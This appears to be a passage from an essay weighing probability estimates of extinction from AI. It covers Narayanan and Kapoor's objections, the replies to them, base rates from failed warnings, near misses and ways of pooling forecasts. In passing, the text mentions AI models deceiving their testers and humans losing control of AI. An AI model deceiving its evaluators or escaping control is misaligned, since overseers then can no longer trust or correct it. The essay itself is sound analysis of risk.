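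AI forecasts can also change what people do about AI. Beard and colleagues assume that published estimates of existential risk describe a future in which people work on the danger about as hard as they do now. They suspect that such estimates are usually too high because they leave out new technology and better government, as Snow's famine forecast did, though economic growth can also make the world more fragile. Many AI forecasters don't state how much effort they assume.

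### The case against AI risk estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor had made the fullest argument against these estimates a year earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from a reference class of similar past cases, as insurers do when they look up accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, so AI differs from elections or wars only in degree, but they think the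 difference is extreme.

Forecasters can also reason from a theory. For asteroids, they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, then use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No accepted theory covers the unknowns about AI, which concern future inventions and governments.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too low to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. The forecasters' written explanations contained speculation and hardly any quantitative models.

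Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not show whose judgement to trust on AI, because skill at forecasting elections need not carry over and scores can't reveal who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and another who never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

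Those numbers are enormous because the two forecasters are tested mostly on questions where they agree. If both instead forecast the same 300 independent events, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, probably none would happen, and that record would favour the better forecaster by about 20 to one. Exaggeration of rare risks can therefore be detected in principle, but the objection still holds for AI, because nobody has 300 independent dangers similar to losing control of AI on which to test forecasters.

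Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and in some circles giving a high number has become a way to show commitment. They add that the log score penalizes forecasts that are too low far more than those that are too high, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to pick the top of their range. They correct that conclusion in a footnote, which explains that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right should report about 5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected losses.

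Narayanan and Kapoor's final, political argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a guess reasonable people can reject isn't good enough. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They favour forecasting when AI will reach particular milestones, because those forecasts can be scored. But in the tournament, most forecasters did badly on such milestones. The superforecasters did worst, although Narayanan and Kapoor had preferred their risk figures to the specialists'.

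### The replies

One reply is that governments can't avoid acting on a probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.02%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the chance were lower, even if nobody writes a number down. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly examines how high a risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

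This works only if people know what a policy would achieve. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the effects of AI policies are as uncertain as the risk, and that limiting access to powerful models might make a catastrophe more likely. Decisions are also a poor guide to what people believe. Several heads of AI companies have put the risk at about 10% to 25% and kept building AI, perhaps because they don't believe their own numbers or because they expect rivals to build the same systems anyway.

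The Metaculus essay argues that even rough numbers reveal disagreements that are hard to see in words. In its example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second had expected the attack and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

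The example supports the argument more strongly than its author seems to have intended, because the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance that it causes extinction, already gives one in 100,000, ten times the stated risk. Nobody could have caught the mistake if that person had only called extinction "very unlikely".

Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. People can therefore express even a lightly held opinion about AI as a number, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it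 can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle but object to using such numbers to make policy.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as though one were certain of safety. It responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had called catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The paper replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The paper also cites early March 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions.

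That is right, but it doesn't settle how much to do. The 1976 swine flu programme also went ahead despite the uncertainty, and the pandemic never came. Narayanan and Kapoor's test has the opposite bias. A policy that is worthwhile even if the risk is negligible must have very small downsides, so the test gives almost no weight to the possibility that the risk is high. One of their readers suggested adding that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

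The two sides agree more on policy than on probabilities. Both support whistleblower protections, incident reporting and more transparency from AI companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise suggests that researchers can ask which assumptions matter most and which measures would work across many conditions, even without a precise probability.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a more basic objection, that no outcome could prove a 30% estimate of doom wrong. This is true of any single forecast of 30%, including one about rain. High estimates with short deadlines are easy to test, because human survival into 2031 would be strong evidence against a forecast of a 95% chance of extinction by 2030. The essay also rejects the defence that a rough number is better than none, arguing that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without agreeing on the chance of a pandemic.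 That is true, but President Ford's swine flu decision shows the harm in having no estimate to revise.

Lohn proposes reporting two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, alongside the usual probability. For example, a die might have three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. At least one side has a star, so the Belief for rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. An expert who gives a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe may have strong evidence both for and against it, or almost none either way. Policymakers could find out which by asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

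These questions would help show what experts disagree about, though Lohn admits that the answers would be just as hard to check as probabilities. People would also still have to choose, just as anyone offered a bet on the star has to decide how many stars to expect on the hidden sides.

### Failed prophets and lucky escapes

People often dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong. algon33's *The doomers were right* sums up this view as the claim that the path of innovation is "lined with skulls of would be doomsayers", and notes that Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee. Astral Codex Ten looked for a valid argument behind the comparison. One possibility was that most technologies turn out safe, but that doesn't cover overpopulation and global cooling, which people also cite and which aren't technologies.

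The record of past warnings could provide a base rate for judging warnings about AI. This would require a fair list of past warnings, including those that came true, and a reason to think that warnings about AI are about as reliable. Nobody has compiled such a list. It would have to include the Shuttle engineers' warnings and pre-2020 warnings of a deadly pandemic. It could not include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

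Even on generous assumptions, the record of failed warnings doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Suppose there have been 20 comparable warnings and all of them failed. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/22, or 4.5%, which is close to the AI researchers' median of 5%. Getting below 0.1% would take about a thousand failed warnings. The record is a good reason to doubt people who are nearly certain of doom, but it is too short to justify near certainty of safety.

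The opposite inference is that humanity has survived only by luck, so the danger must be great. Survival alone doesn't support this, because survival is more likely in a safe world. Near misses support it only if they would be less common in a safe world. Suppose a serious false alarm happens in 90% of decades in a dangerous world and 30% of decades in a safe one, and leads to war 40% of the time in the dangerous world and 5% in the safe one. A decade with an alarm but no war is then 1.9 times as likely in the dangerous world. If alarms were equally common in both worlds, such a decade would be 1.6 times as likely in the safe one.

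Beard and colleagues mention Gordon Woo's proposal to include near misses in risk estimates, because short records tend to leave out rare events. For AI, people would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss. A model's deception of its testers may be an early sign of disaster or the sort of fault that testing finds in any new technology. Evidence of how often such behaviour gets past testing would help distinguish the two.

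### Which lessons carry over

The advice to name an event and a deadline applies to AI unchanged, because it rests on logic. No amount of time could show Morgenthau's prediction of nuclear war to be wrong, and the same is true of an undated probability of doom. *Stop talking about p(doom)* makes a related objection, that people use "p(doom)" for many different outcomes. A deadline isn't enough for predictions of extinction, so forecasters should also predict smaller AI disasters.

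Outcomes provide less support than one might expect for distrusting estimates built on long chains of probabilities. Events have not refuted Mueller's twenty steps to nuclear terrorism or Fouchier's calculation for his laboratory. The case against both is that they assumed too much independence between steps and too much certainty about each one. The reactor study did much better because it had records of pumps and valves. AI chains have no such records, so there is even more reason to distrust them. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives an example. Multiplying through 11 claims gave about 37.5%, and an adjustment for bias and omissions cut this to 3.38%. The adjustment changed the answer more than tenfold, so the 3.38% figure depended at least as much on the adjustment as on the chain. A year later the estimate was 17.42%.

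The evidence for adding model uncertainty comes from physics and engineering, where a single omission spoiled calculations such as the predicted yield of Castle Bravo. AI forecasts seldom come from a formal model, but they can be wrong in the same way. Adding model uncertainty matters mainly when an estimate is very low or very high. Someone who shares LeCun's view that the risk is below 0.01%, but gives the researchers' 5% one chance in 20 of being right, should put the risk at 0.25% or more. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but gives the 5% one chance in ten, should lower their estimate to about 90%.

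Pooling has the best record of the four. It helped in the 2022 tournament, and Tetlock and colleagues found that averages beat most individuals on proliferation and borders, with the largest gains at 25 years. But it could not correct the error about AI progress that most of the tournament's forecasters shared. Experts on AI risk could share errors too, because they tend to read the same arguments. Lohn illustrates the effect of shared evidence with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If their evidence is independent, their combined confidence could be 32% or 4%, depending on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence in safety. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a formula that gives an answer between 15% and 20%.

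Forecasts are hardest to combine when two groups disagree as much as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where the worried group gave 20% and the sceptics 0.12%. The ordinary average is 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1.5%. Both methods are standard, and no resolved forecast shows which one suits AI.
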